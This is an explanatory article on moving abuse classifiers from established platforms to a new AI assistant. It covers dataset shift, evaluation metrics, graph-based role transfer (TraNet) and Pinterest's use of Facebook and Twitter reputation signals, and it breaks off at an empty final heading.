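# Moving Abuse Classifiers from Established Platforms to New AI Products, and How Label Shift Breaks the Transfer

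## What it means to move a classifier, and what can change on the way

An abuse classifier is a model that reads some activity on an online service, such as a post, a conversation or an account's record, and returns a score for how likely that activity is to break the service's rules. Spam filters are a familiar example. Most abuse classifiers learn from past cases that people have judged. Established services may have years of such cases, but a new service has few. It can instead take a classifier trained on an older platform and apply it to its own users, either unchanged or after some adjustment.

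A company that launched an AI assistant three weeks ago might have confirmed only nine abusive accounts, most of them writing phishing emails and two running romance scams. That is too few to train a classifier, let alone test one. The company's owner might also run a ten-year-old messaging platform with a good classifier for fraudulent accounts. How much of that classifier would still work on the assistant depends on how the two services differ, starting with the data available for training.

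### What an older platform has

The messaging platform has labels, meaning past cases with a verdict attached. Each enforcement decision adds a label, and appeals check existing ones. AI products also accumulate many labels once they have run for a while. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and the company overturned 42,000 bans. Those reversals are valuable training material because each is a mistake that has had a second review. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also lists user reports as a source, alongside the company's own detection systems.

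However, accounts can be banned for reasons other than misuse. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations as one ground for a ban and signing up from an unsupported location as another. A misuse classifier trained on the raw list of bans would therefore learn partly to flag accounts from unsupported locations.

An old platform can also compare what an account did this week with what it did last year, while on the assistant every account is at most three weeks old. It can see who writes to whom and who has marked whom as a friend, but people mostly use an assistant alone and leave few such links. An old platform also has a stock of known attack patterns. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material after matching uploads against hashes (digital fingerprints) of known files, and 2,018 after a classifier flagged material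 with no known hash. A new platform can use a shared list of hashes from its first day, but few other kinds of abuse repeat so exactly.

This shortage is called the cold-start problem. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) places it in the first of four stages of abuse detection: making labels, detecting abuse, handling reviews and appeals, and auditing. The problem is partly circular because many of the labels come from reviews and appeals, and a product that isn't detecting any abuse has little to review.

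### Source, target and transfer

The source is the platform whose data trained the classifier, and the target is the platform that receives the classifier. Transfer learning uses what a model learned on the source to improve prediction on the target, where the two differ in their data, their task or both. *Understanding Social Networks using Transfer Learning* (Sun, Staab and Kunegis, 2019) takes this definition from the computer scientists Pan and Yang. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) describes the usual situation as plenty of labelled source examples and few labelled target ones, which is also the assistant's situation.

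*Domain Adaptation for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) defines domain adaptation as the narrower case of transfer learning in which the task stays the same and only the data differ. Using fraudulent accounts from the messaging platform to help find fraudulent accounts on the assistant is domain adaptation, while using them to help find people who ask for malware is transfer learning in the wider sense, because the task has changed. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) further divides domain adaptation by the target data available: unlabelled data only (unsupervised), some labels as well (semi-supervised), or labelled data in both source and target (supervised). The company had no target data before launch. It was in the unsupervised case the day after launch and has just reached the semi-supervised one.

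Copying a classifier to a new platform unchanged is risky even when the task is the same, because the same feature can mean different things on the two platforms. Sun and colleagues give the example of a user with 20 friends, who may be influential in a classroom network but is an ordinary user on Facebook. They also warn that careless transfer can make predictions worse, which is known as negative transfer.

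### Three kinds of shift

Write x for what the classifier sees (the words of a message, the age of an account, how many messages it sends in an hour) and y for the correct label, abusive or benign. The joint distribution p(x, y) is the probability of meeting a given input together with a given label, and it splits in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

In the first form, p(y) is the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of cases that are truly abusive. The class-conditional distribution, p(x | y), describes what inputs look like within the abusive or benign class. In the second form, p(x) is the mix of inputs regardless of label, and p(y | x) is the chance that a given input is abusive. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies kinds of shift by which of these four terms change between source and target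 and which stay the same.

Under **label shift**, the base rate p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of a spam filter trained on mail that is half spam and then used where a tenth of the mail is spam. Spam and ordinary mail each look the same as before, but a borderline message, such as one with a suspicious link, is less likely to be spam because most of the mail is now innocent. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of a cough, which is normally a weak sign of pneumonia but a much stronger one during an epidemic.

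Under **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs p(x) changes, but the correct label for any given input does not. The messaging platform carries short notes between people, while the assistant receives pasted contracts, homework and code. A fake bank notice is a scam in either place. But the classifier's training data contained hardly any inputs of two thousand words, so its scores for them are close to guesswork. González and colleagues note that Twitter caused the same kind of shift for anyone measuring opinion there when it raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. Tweets got longer, but their length did not make them more or less favourable.

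**Definition shift** means that the same input deserves a different label on the target because the rules or the uses differ. Most of the literature calls this concept shift. A photograph of a naked body may be acceptable in a medical teaching app and forbidden in an app for families. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test from such cases in *PolicyShiftGuard*, with 265 images under 28 policies; 262 of the images are allowed under some of the policies shown with them and blocked under others. The main score, out of 100, gives credit only when a model changes its answer correctly as the policy changes. Llama Guard 4, a guard model (one that classifies content as allowed or not), scored 1.6. The best general-purpose model they tried, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 50.6, and a small model they trained on matched pairs of policies scored 72.1. The images sit near policy boundaries by design,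 so ordinary traffic would contain far fewer reversals. Even so, a score near zero means that a model's answers depend on the image and very little on the policy.

Label shift also changes p(y | x), so it can look like definition shift. But a new base rate multiplies the odds of abuse by the same factor for every input, whereas a new rule reverses the label on some inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. One remedy for a new rule is to include the rule in the input. *CoPE* (2025) describes a labelling model whose training data paired the same content with many slightly different policies, and so with contradictory labels, which meant the model had to rely on the policy text to choose between them.

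The shifts are easy to confuse in published figures. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes to events in the world. The base rate did change, but this is probably not pure label shift, since footage of a new war or attack may not resemble older footage. Nudity on Instagram also appeared to rise, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that the company had changed how it trains reviewers and runs reviews, which affected the labels, so the posts themselves may have changed little.

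People often use "label shift" loosely for all three. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses it for a change in p(y | x) with p(x) fixed, which is definition shift. Raschka correctly says that the class-conditional distribution stays fixed under label shift, but writes that distribution as p(y | x), which is what stays fixed under covariate shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues had already called the field's inconsistent vocabulary a disservice in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012). From here on, label shift means only a change in the base rate while each class keeps its appearance.

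Telling the shifts apart on a real platform is harder than defining them. Suppose accounts that send bursts of near-identical text are three times as common on the assistant as on the messaging platform. If this is because scammers have multiplied, each such account is more likely to be abusive than it was on the messaging platform. If the assistant attracts more people who send in bursts, honest and dishonest alike, that likelihood is unchanged. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. The choice of which shift to assume therefore has to rest on an argument about how the abuse comes about.

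Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve label shift for problems in which the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift for problems in which the features determine the class. They put credit card fraud in the second group, which is debatable, since a thief's purchases look odd because a thief is making them. Covariate shift fits better when a single message is judged under a written policy, because the text and the policy together determine the label. Label shift is therefore easier to defend as an assumption about accounts than about messages.

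Several things can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the problem too hard to solve when both factors of the joint distribution change, and Lipton and colleagues say that adaptation from unlabelled target data is impossible without some assumption about what stays fixed. This makes the nine confirmed accounts valuable despite their small number, because they are the company's only direct evidence on whether abuse of its assistant looks like abuse of the messaging platform.

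### Measuring a classifier

Suppose the company's staff check 1,000 accounts by hand and compare their verdicts with the borrowed classifier's flags.

| | Abusive | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of abusive accounts that the classifier flagged, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign accounts that it flagged, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one class, so label shift doesn't change them. Precision depends on both classes and falls as abuse gets rarer. Meta reports that its enforcement precision in mid-2026 averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures measure wrongful removals, but estimating how much abuse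 the company missed would require recall.

All three figures depend on the cut-off, the score at which the classifier starts flagging. Two others, AUC and AUPRC, summarise its behaviour over every possible cut-off. AUC is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a random abusive case scores higher than a random benign one, and the base rate does not affect it. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and it does depend on the base rate. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 at any base rate, but an AUPRC of about 0.1 in the table above and about 0.001 where one account in a thousand is abusive. An AUPRC of 0.3 can therefore be poor on one platform and excellent on another.

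A classifier is calibrated when its scores match real frequencies, so that nine in ten cases scored 0.9 are abusive. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the cases. A badly calibrated classifier can still sort a queue for human reviewers, but a rule that suspends every account scored above 0.9 depends on calibrated scores. González and colleagues point out that a classifier cannot in general be calibrated for two samples with different base rates.

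### Messages, sessions and accounts

A classifier can judge a message, a session or an account. A message is one input or one reply. A session is a whole conversation, and it can be abusive even when no single message is, as when someone asks for a scam script in six innocent-looking pieces. An account covers everything one user has done, along with sign-up details, payment and timing. Bans for repeated violations belong at the account level because they depend on the user's history.

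The base rate depends on whether the unit is an account, a session or a message, so it means little until the unit is clear. If an account has 40 sessions and 600 messages, and three messages in one session ask for phishing emails, that is one abusive account out of one, one abusive session out of 40, and three abusive messages out of 600. Published figures show a similar spread, although they concern different kinds of abuse. Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in the last quarter of 2025, while the rates for the content categories above stay near 0.1% or 0.2%.

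Errors on individual messages also add up at the account level. With a false-positive rate of 1% per message, an innocent user who sends 600 messages can expect about six flags, so a company that suspended accounts on the first flag would lose most of its heaviest users. A message classifier can supply features for judging accounts, such as the share of messages flagged in a week, but the account-level decision needs account-level labels, and the assistant has nine of them.

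## Trusted users and administrators: classifiers moved between web communities

Some platforms have no labels at all, not even nine confirmed accounts. For this harder case, Jun Sun, Jérôme Kunegis and Steffen Staab wanted to use classifiers trained on older communities to tell the operator of a new website which users were trustworthy or acted as administrators. *Predicting User Roles in Social Networks using Transfer Learning with Feature Transformation* (Sun, Kunegis and Staab, 2016), a workshop paper, described a first version of their method. The fuller version, TraNet, appeared in the 2019 paper that compared having 20 friends in a classroom with having 20 friends on Facebook.

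TraNet takes the general pattern of where trusted people tend to sit in one site's network of who interacts with whom and applies it to another site. It doesn't follow individuals between sites, as Pinterest did with linked accounts. It ignores message content and users' locations because these differ from site to site, while every social network has a structure.

### Thirty numbers for each user

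TraNet treats a platform as a graph. Each user is a node, and each interaction, such as a comment on someone's post, is a directed link. It starts from five features of every user:

- degree, the total number of links;
- indegree, the number of incoming links;
- outdegree, the number of outgoing links;
- local clustering coefficient, the chance that two of the user's contacts are linked to each other;
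- PageRank, the share of time an imaginary surfer would spend at this user while following links at random and occasionally jumping to a random user.

The next step rescales the degrees and PageRank so that values from different platforms are comparable. The clustering coefficient is already a probability, so it stays as it is.

TraNet then averages each feature over a user's neighbours. The first round gives, for example, the mean degree of those neighbours. The second round averages the first-round results in the same way, and so on for five rounds. The original five features and the five rounds of averages make 30 numbers per user. Sun and colleagues stopped at five rounds because new averages were by then largely redundant, correlating above 0.9 with earlier ones in most of their networks.

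Finally, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) learns to predict the source labels from these numbers. A new platform's operator calculates the same 30 numbers for its users and runs the trained forest on them. Each platform's rescaling uses only its own data, so the forest can be trained before the new platform exists.

### Making degrees comparable

In many social networks, the number of contacts per user roughly follows a power law, so most users have a few contacts and a small number have a great many. The probability that a user has d contacts is proportional to d^(−α), and a larger α makes well-connected users rarer. If the smallest number of contacts is 1, the share of users with at least d contacts is d^(−(α−1)).

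TraNet maps every network onto one standard power law with an exponent of 2, in which the share of users with a value of at least x' is 1/x'. Setting the two shares equal gives the transformation:

1/x' = d^(−(α−1)), so x' = d^(α−1)

An x' of 1,000 means that one user in 1,000 has at least this many contacts. Suppose one network has α = 2.5 and another has α = 2.

| Contacts (d) | Share with at least d, α = 2.5 | x' | Share with at least d, α = 2 | x' |
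|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% | 32 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 31,623 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Someone with 100 contacts on the first network gets the same x' as someone with 1,000 on the second. Without the transformation, a classifier trained on the first network to select users with at least 100 contacts would select 1% of users on the second network instead of 0.1%.

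PageRank has a similar problem with size. The values in a network add up to 1, so the average is 0.001 among 1,000 users and 0.000001 among a million. TraNet divides each value by the lowest value possible in that network. If the surfer jumps 15% of the time and everyone has outgoing links, the average user then scores about 6.7 in both networks.

A simpler option is to replace each value with its quantile, the share of users below it. Sun and colleagues tried this in 2016 and it didn't help. They explained that quantiles lose information. For example, five users with 1, 0, 1, 5 and 2 contacts get the same quantiles as five with 1, 0, 1, 5 and 4. That is probably only part of the reason. Under an exact power law, x' depends only on the quantile, and decision trees use only the order of values, so the two methods should give the same result for a user's own degree. They would differ in the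 averages over neighbours, because one neighbour with an x' of 1,000 raises the mean a lot, while a quantile of 0.999 barely moves it.

Under label shift, rescaling by platform can also make similar spammers look different on the two platforms. Suppose spammers have about 100 contacts on both platforms but are ten times as common on the target. They make high degrees more common there, so the fitted α falls and 100 contacts give a lower x' than on the source.

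### Trust: from Slashdot and Epinions to a business forum

For the trust experiment, Sun and colleagues used two source networks. On Slashdot, a technology news site, 79,120 users had marked each other as friends or foes 515,397 times. On Epinions, a product review site, 131,828 users had made 841,372 statements of trust or distrust. The target was ARIS, a business process software community run by the German company Software AG. Of its 4,216 active users, who had written 20,538 comments in 9,566 threads, 885 had trusted status.

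The table gives each method's AUC for picking out the trusted users on ARIS.

| Method | From Slashdot | From Epinions |
|---|---|---|
| Source classifier, features not transformed | 0.763 | 0.676 |
| SVD | 0.609 | 0.686 |
| TrAdaBoost | 0.670 | 0.689 |
| TraNet | 0.826 | 0.750 |

A classifier trained on part of ARIS itself reached 0.859. TraNet closed about two thirds of the gap between the untransformed classifier and that figure when transferring from Slashdot, and about two fifths when transferring from Epinions.

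The choice of source mattered as much as the transformation. The untransformed classifier from Slashdot did slightly better than TraNet from Epinions. Both sites look like reasonable sources for a forum, and an operator with no labels could not check which was better.

The two rival methods were SVD, which compresses the features into a smaller set of combined ones, and TrAdaBoost, which adjusts the weight of each training example. Both slightly improved transfer from Epinions, but with Slashdot as the source, both did clearly worse than the untransformed classifier, which is called negative transfer. TrAdaBoost did worse even though, unlike TraNet, it requires some labels from the target.

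### Administrators on Wikipedia

The second task was to find administrators from the messages that Wikipedia users leave on each other's talk pages. In 2016 Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on each of 28 language editions and tested it on the other 27, which made 756 pairs. To their surprise, these classifiers did better on average than those trained and tested on the same edition, even with no transformation. They suggested that the same-edition classifiers did worse because they had only part of the edition's data to learn from. The transformations added about 1% to the average AUC for administrators and 6% for bots, which were harder to identify.

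The TraNet paper kept only the 14 editions with at least 25 administrators, which left 182 pairs. TraNet's mean AUC was 0.982, this time below the 0.997 for training within an edition. TraNet again improved on untransformed transfer by only a little over 1%, so it succeeded mostly because the editions were already alike. SVD averaged 0.782 and TrAdaBoost 0.605, both far below the untransformed classifier.

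The 182 pairs are weaker evidence than 182 independent tests would be, because they come from only 14 networks, each used 13 times as a source and 13 times as a target. All 14 networks also share one platform design. Talk pages and the job of an administrator work in much the same way in every edition. Moving a classifier from a forum to a marketplace would be a much harder test.

Administrators also stand out partly because of their job. People write to them because they are administrators, and the features draw on those messages. The classifier can therefore identify people who already do the job, but the operators of a new platform may want to know whom to appoint.

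### Doubts about the trust result

The ARIS experiment did cross between quite different platforms, so it is the more relevant of the two for a new product. But its source labels came from an algorithm, not from human judgements. Sun and colleagues calculated who was trusted on Slashdot and Epinions with EigenTrust, which gives a user a high score when users with high scores trust them. PageRank, one of the classifier's features, works in much the same way, so in training the forest was largely learning to reproduce one graph calculation from another.

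The ARIS labels came from the community itself, so an AUC of 0.826 shows that calculated trust overlaps with human trust. The overlap may mostly reflect activity, since people who comment a lot and receive many replies tend to become trusted. An operator could rank users by number of replies without data from a source platform, but the paper doesn't compare TraNet with such a ranking.

The method also covers few users. ARIS had 394,716 registered users when the researchers collected the data, and the network includes only 4,216 of them, about 1%. The method has no interaction data for the rest. A newly launched platform would have even fewer interactions, and neither paper used one as a target.

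AUC also doesn't reflect the base rate. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two classes, an AUC of 0.982 corresponds to a recall of about 91% at a false-positive rate of 5%. The highest share of administrators in any of the 28 editions was 0.72%, or 72 people among 10,000 users. The classifier would flag 65 of them along with 496 other people, a precision of 12%. On ARIS, under the same assumption and at the same false-positive rate, TraNet's lower AUC of 0.826 gives a recall of 37% but a precision of about 67%, because a fifth of the users are trusted.

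Even that fifth is uncertain, because the 2016 paper gives the same numbers of users, threads and comments for ARIS but puts the trusted share at around 40%, which would raise the precision to about 83%. The TraNet paper doesn't give the share of trusted users in the two source networks, so nobody can work out how large the label shift was.

The experiment closest to abuse detection is in the 2016 paper. Boards.ie, a large Irish forum, had banned 9,420 of the 66,931 users in the data (14.1%). Sun and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise banned users and three others to recognise administrators, moderators and subscribers, then applied all four to ARIS. They had no labels for these roles on ARIS, so they checked what share of the top-ranked users were trusted. The share was above average among likely administrators, moderators and subscribers, and below average among likely banned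 users. This is encouraging but indirect, because the check can't separate people who deserve a ban from newcomers with two comments, who are also unlikely to have trusted status.

Nobody in these experiments was trying to fool the classifier. Administrators have no reason to hide, but a spammer who learns that the classifier uses incoming links can open 20 accounts and have the others comment on the first.

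### Earlier results on other networks

The idea of repeatedly averaging over neighbours came from ReFeX, a method Henderson, Gallagher and colleagues (2011) introduced in *It's Who You Know*. They used it to work out whether each computer in a company network mainly handled web, domain-name or peer-to-peer traffic. A classifier trained on four days of one company's traffic was 77% accurate on another company's network. When they trained on a single day, accuracy ranged from 55% to 85% depending on the day.

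The base rates also varied widely. Peer-to-peer machines made up 12% to 62% of the labelled machines on the four training days, and 16% on the target. The neighbour averages did worse than simpler features only when the classifier was trained on the day with 62%. Label shift could produce this result, but a single case is weak evidence for it.

A year later the same group compressed 373 of these features into nine structural roles, such as the centre of a star, a node whose contacts mostly have no links to each other. *RolX* (Henderson, Gallagher and colleagues, 2012) reported a mean accuracy of 85% for transfer between the two company networks using roles, against 71% using the raw features. A 2016 blog post, also titled *RolX*, on the site of the owner of TraNet's code questioned whether a role means the same thing in two networks, and called the legitimacy of the transfer "still a question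 mark". Henderson and colleagues had defined the roles on one network and applied the same definitions to the others, which keeps the calculation consistent. The meaning of a role could still differ between networks, since a node at the centre of a star could be a helpful moderator on one forum and a spammer on another.

Tang, Lou and Kleinberg (2012), in *Inferring Social Ties across Heterogeneous Networks*, classified the links between users instead of the users. Their model, TranFG, relies on patterns that social theory predicts in any network, such as the tendency of people with a mutual friend to be friends with each other. When 10% of Slashdot's links were labeled, adding data from Epinions raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 70% to 88%.

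That gain looks smaller next to the base rate. Friend links make up 76.7% of the Slashdot data, so calling every link a friendship would score about 87%. From Slashdot to Epinions, every method scored about 94% and transfer added nothing. Calling every Epinions link trusting would score about 92%.

Tang and colleagues also found that the expected triangles of friends were about equally common in three networks when they counted declared friendships or trust. When they counted communication, the rate differed by a factor of nearly seven. TraNet's trust experiment moved between these two kinds of ties, from declared ones on Slashdot and Epinions to comments on ARIS.

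### Graph neural networks and the Twitch test

Most later research on this problem uses graph neural networks, which also combine a user's features with those of neighbours but learn from data how to combine them. Many of these methods train a domain-invariant representation, an internal encoding designed so that a second model cannot tell source users from target users. Unlike TraNet, they need the target's unlabelled data during training.

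Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting, Benchmarking and Understanding Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation*, compared 16 such methods on 74 pairs of networks. One dataset, which is close to a moderation problem, covers users of the streaming site Twitch in six language communities. The task is to use their friendships, favourite games, location and streaming habits to predict who uses explicit language. In the three Twitch transfers the paper highlights, AUCs ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.62. No method exceeded 0.56 from English to Russian. Simple graph networks with standard alignment did about as well as most specialised methods.

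The contrast with Wikipedia's 0.982 makes sense, because being an administrator depends largely on a person's position in the network, while swearing on a stream does not. The Twitch communities also differ a lot in their base rates, and models that ignored neighbours generally did better there.

Newer methods have not solved the problem. In *Graph Domain Adaptation Does Not End with Representation Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a plain graph network trained only on the source scored 56.2 from German to English Twitch and 57.3 in the other direction. Scores are macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the two classes, out of 100. PairAlign, a method that corrects for label shift among other things, reached 60.1 and 63.7. Another adaptation method, TDSS, scored 53.6 and 40.1, below the plain network in both directions. *Rethinking Propagation for Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation*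 (2024) had already reported this kind of negative transfer on social networks and attributed it to linked users often having different labels.

Transfer is difficult partly because several things shift at once. *Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency* (2025) argues that covariate shift alone often can't explain the differences between graphs, because the right label for a given input may also change. *Bridging Source and Target Domains via Link Prediction for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Graphs* (2025) isolated label shift using artificial source and target graphs with different proportions of two classes. Adding links between the two graphs drew each target class towards the matching source class. On real platforms, a model would have to predict which users to link.

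In 2026, Liu and colleagues instead added a second classifier that doesn't use the graph. Across their 16 transfers, only this classifier was right on 16% of the target nodes. Combining the two raised macro-F1 by 10.6 points on blog networks but by only 1.4 on Twitch. The best weighting depends on how well each classifier performs on the target, and an operator needs target labels to measure that. Users of an AI assistant rarely interact with each other, so the combined system would have to rely almost entirely on the graph-free classifier.

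## Pinterest, 2016: judging new accounts by their Facebook and Twitter histories

Someone who uses an AI assistant alone may still have an eight-year-old Facebook account with an unremarkable record, which a new service could use on the day the person signs up. This transfers a person's record between platforms, whereas TraNet transfers a model. *Strengthening Weak Identities Through Inter-Domain Trust Transfer* (Venkatadri, Goga and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to do this and tests it with Facebook and Twitter as the sources and Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, as the target. It uses public profiles, so its results concern what Pinterest could have done, not what it did.

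They started with the problem of weak identities, meaning accounts that anyone can open without proving who they are. A spammer who loses one account opens another with a clean record. Platforms often respond by restricting newcomers. Reddit, for example, strictly limited how often new users could post until they had a record of good behaviour. But attackers can still do damage before anyone notices them, and honest newcomers have to wait.

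### Linking, exporting and calibrating

The target first has to know that two accounts belong to the same person. The easiest way is social login, where a user signs in to the target with an existing Facebook or Twitter account. The target can also ask the user to prove ownership of an older account by posting a code from it. Without involving the user, the platforms can compare hashed email addresses, or the target can search other sites for a matching name, photograph and location. Venkatadri and colleagues prefer social login because the user and both platforms consent to it.

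The source can then send either reputation signals, which are facts about past activity such as the account's age or number of friends, or a verdict, which is its estimate of how likely the account is to break the rules. A verdict draws on everything the source has learned from earlier attacks, so it is the better choice when people who misbehave on one site also misbehave on the other.

However, a verdict also depends on the source platform's rules. Facebook had a strict real-name policy, so it might distrust an account with an invented name. That verdict would be of little use to Twitter, which didn't require real names. This is definition shift, and it affects verdicts more than signals because the target platform judges signals for itself.

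In the last step, calibration, the target learns what each signal predicts on its own site. It takes accounts that misbehaved there and accounts that did not, and trains a classifier f on everything it knows about both groups:

trust in an account = f(information from source 1, …, information from source n, record on the target)

Calibration can show whether 1,000 Twitter followers are better evidence than 100 Facebook friends. The target platform only has to measure how well each signal separates the two groups, without interpreting the signal. If a user hasn't linked a Twitter account, the classifier treats the Twitter signals as missing and uses the rest.

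### The test on 1.7 million accounts

In July 2013, Venkatadri and colleagues collected reputation signals for a random sample of 1.7 million Pinterest accounts. They checked 11 months later which accounts had misbehaved. They counted 107,372 as untrustworthy, including 74,549 suspended accounts. Most of the others had unusually high shares of links that Pinterest had blocked or that led to disreputable sites.

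A smaller group came from a black-market service that boosts the popularity of images. The researchers subscribed to it, collected the 135 images it asked members to promote in one day, and found 1,706 accounts that had promoted at least two of them.

| | Random accounts | Suspended accounts | Black-market accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in with Facebook | 55% | 25% | 31% |
| Signed in with Twitter | 7% | 13% | 21% |
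| Signed in with email | 38% | 62% | 48% |
| Linked Twitter account suspended | 4% | 36.1% | 8.4% |
| Linked Facebook account suspended | 3.4% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

If Pinterest had suspended a user, Twitter was nine times as likely as usual to have suspended the user's linked account, and Facebook was just under three times as likely. Venkatadri and colleagues suggest that Facebook suspended accounts less readily than Twitter did and concentrated on removing the offending activity.

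The login choices probably reflect cost. The researchers checked eight black-market services and found median prices of 51 cents for a Facebook account, 9 cents for a Twitter account and 1 cent for a Hotmail address. When they tried to open accounts from a single internet address over two days, Facebook asked for phone verification after two accounts, while Hotmail allowed eight without it. A signal is useful only if trustworthy and untrustworthy accounts differ on it and it is hard to fake. Account age meets both conditions fairly well, since a five-year-old Twitter account cost $2, about 22 times as much as a new one.

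A Twitter login by itself was no sign of good behaviour. The login shares and suspension counts imply that about 2% of people who signed in with Facebook were suspended, compared with 7% to 8% of those who used either Twitter or email. Twitter data was informative only when it included details such as the account's age, its followers and whether Twitter had suspended it.

Venkatadri and colleagues trained two logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of signals into a probability of misbehaviour, to measure how much the outside information helped. One used only an account's age, followers and ratio of followers to followed accounts on Pinterest. The other added the signals from Facebook and Twitter. Each model ranked the accounts in the 40% of the data held back for testing. The researchers then declared as many accounts trustworthy as they could while keeping the group's purity (the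 share that really were trustworthy) at 97.5%. They could declare 20.2% of accounts trustworthy with the Pinterest signals alone and 47.6% with all the signals.

The extra accounts were mostly young. With Pinterest's own signals, the model cleared only accounts that were at least 15 months old. The outside signals let it clear accounts more than 10 months earlier according to the body of the paper, or about a year earlier according to its abstract. This worked because the average user's history was three years longer on Facebook than on Pinterest, and two years longer on Twitter.

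These results depend on the base rate. Only 6.3% of the accounts were untrustworthy, so clearing every account would have given a purity of 93.7%. Among 10,000 accounts, about 630 would be untrustworthy. The model with all the signals would clear 4,760 accounts, including about 119 untrustworthy ones. That is about half of the trustworthy accounts and 19% of the untrustworthy ones. If a fifth of a platform's accounts were untrustworthy, the same two rates would give a purity of only 91%.

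The labels are also ambiguous, because Pinterest showed the same error page for a suspended account as for one that its owner had deleted. The researchers couldn't tell the two apart on Facebook either. Someone who grew tired of social media and deleted both accounts would count as an untrustworthy Pinterest user with a suspended Facebook account, making the link between Facebook suspension and untrustworthiness on Pinterest look stronger than it is. The paper also doesn't say when the researchers checked for suspensions on Facebook and Twitter. If they did so after July 2013, the model used some information that Pinterest would not have had when it needed to judge the accounts.

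### A target with nothing to calibrate on

Pinterest was about three years old in 2013, and the training data contained roughly 64,000 untrustworthy accounts, while a new platform has almost none. For a new platform, Venkatadri and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the target could skip calibration and treat anyone with an account on the source as trustworthy, which means relying entirely on the source to have removed its fake accounts.

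The risk of trusting another platform's logins depends on the platform. If Pinterest had trusted every Facebook login from the start, it would have admitted a group with a suspension rate of about 2%, less than half the overall rate of 4.4%. Trusting every Twitter login would have admitted a group with an above-average rate. A new platform couldn't make this comparison until it had suspensions of its own. Black-market account prices might help it choose, since they don't depend on its labels, and in this case they did point to Facebook as the safer source.

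The nine abusive accounts confirmed on the new assistant are too few to help much with calibration. Suppose three of them belonged to people who also had an old account on the company's messaging platform. The true share among abusive users could then plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. If half of the honest users had old accounts, the company couldn't tell whether having one made a user more or less likely to be abusive.

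However, a platform can limit its risk while it collects labels. Venkatadri and colleagues point out that if linking is optional, attackers will leave their bad accounts unlinked. They propose limiting the privileges of new users who can't show a good record elsewhere, so that attackers gain nothing by hiding a bad one. A new assistant could let everyone write emails but require a linked account to send them in bulk. The company would still need to collect labels from both linked and unlinked users. If it investigated only unlinked users, it would find abuse only among them and wrongly conclude that linking was a good sign.

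### Privacy, newcomers and bought accounts

Even a harmless-looking signal can reveal something private, such as a user's age if teenagers upload photographs more often than adults and the source exports each user's upload rate. Venkatadri and colleagues suggest t-closeness, which makes the exported values coarser by grouping them until the users who share a value have about the same mix of ages, or of any other sensitive attribute, as the whole user base. Coarser values reveal less about a user's age but may also be less useful for predicting behaviour.

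The link can also expose a user's personal details by leading the target to a public profile. The source can issue an anonymous identifier instead, but a determined target may still find the profile through a search engine. Matching users without their involvement could also conflict with privacy law.

Venkatadri and colleagues ask whether a site should treat people differently for misbehaving elsewhere, and answer that calibration lets the target site interpret the record in its own context. This is a reasonable answer for people with a bad record, but it does less for people with no record. More than 90% of the email users in the sample kept their Pinterest accounts, yet the model would tend to trust them less because suspended users also favoured email. People who avoid Facebook for good reasons, or who are just young, would wait longer for privileges than equally well-intentioned people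 with a longer history online.

Attackers can also buy accounts that already have a history. DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* describes a persistent market in aged and verified accounts for social media, email and advertising platforms. A bought account passes both an age check and the test Venkatadri and colleagues used to catch accounts opened in bulk, which checks whether the source account was created just before the target account. The source platform is more likely to notice the sale, for instance through a sudden change in where the owner logs in, but this would help the target platform only if the source sent it an updated signal.

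Passing a phone check is also cheap. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced a daily index of the price of text-message verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The average price was 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X (formerly Twitter) and $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* These prices are for one verification code, so they aren't directly comparable with the 51 cents for a complete Facebook account in the 2016 study. Still, at these prices, a phone check probably deters only people who expect to earn very little from each account. Paying $2 for an account's history might deter someone who sells likes by the thousand, but a romance scammer could earn that back from one victim.

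### Trusted access to AI models

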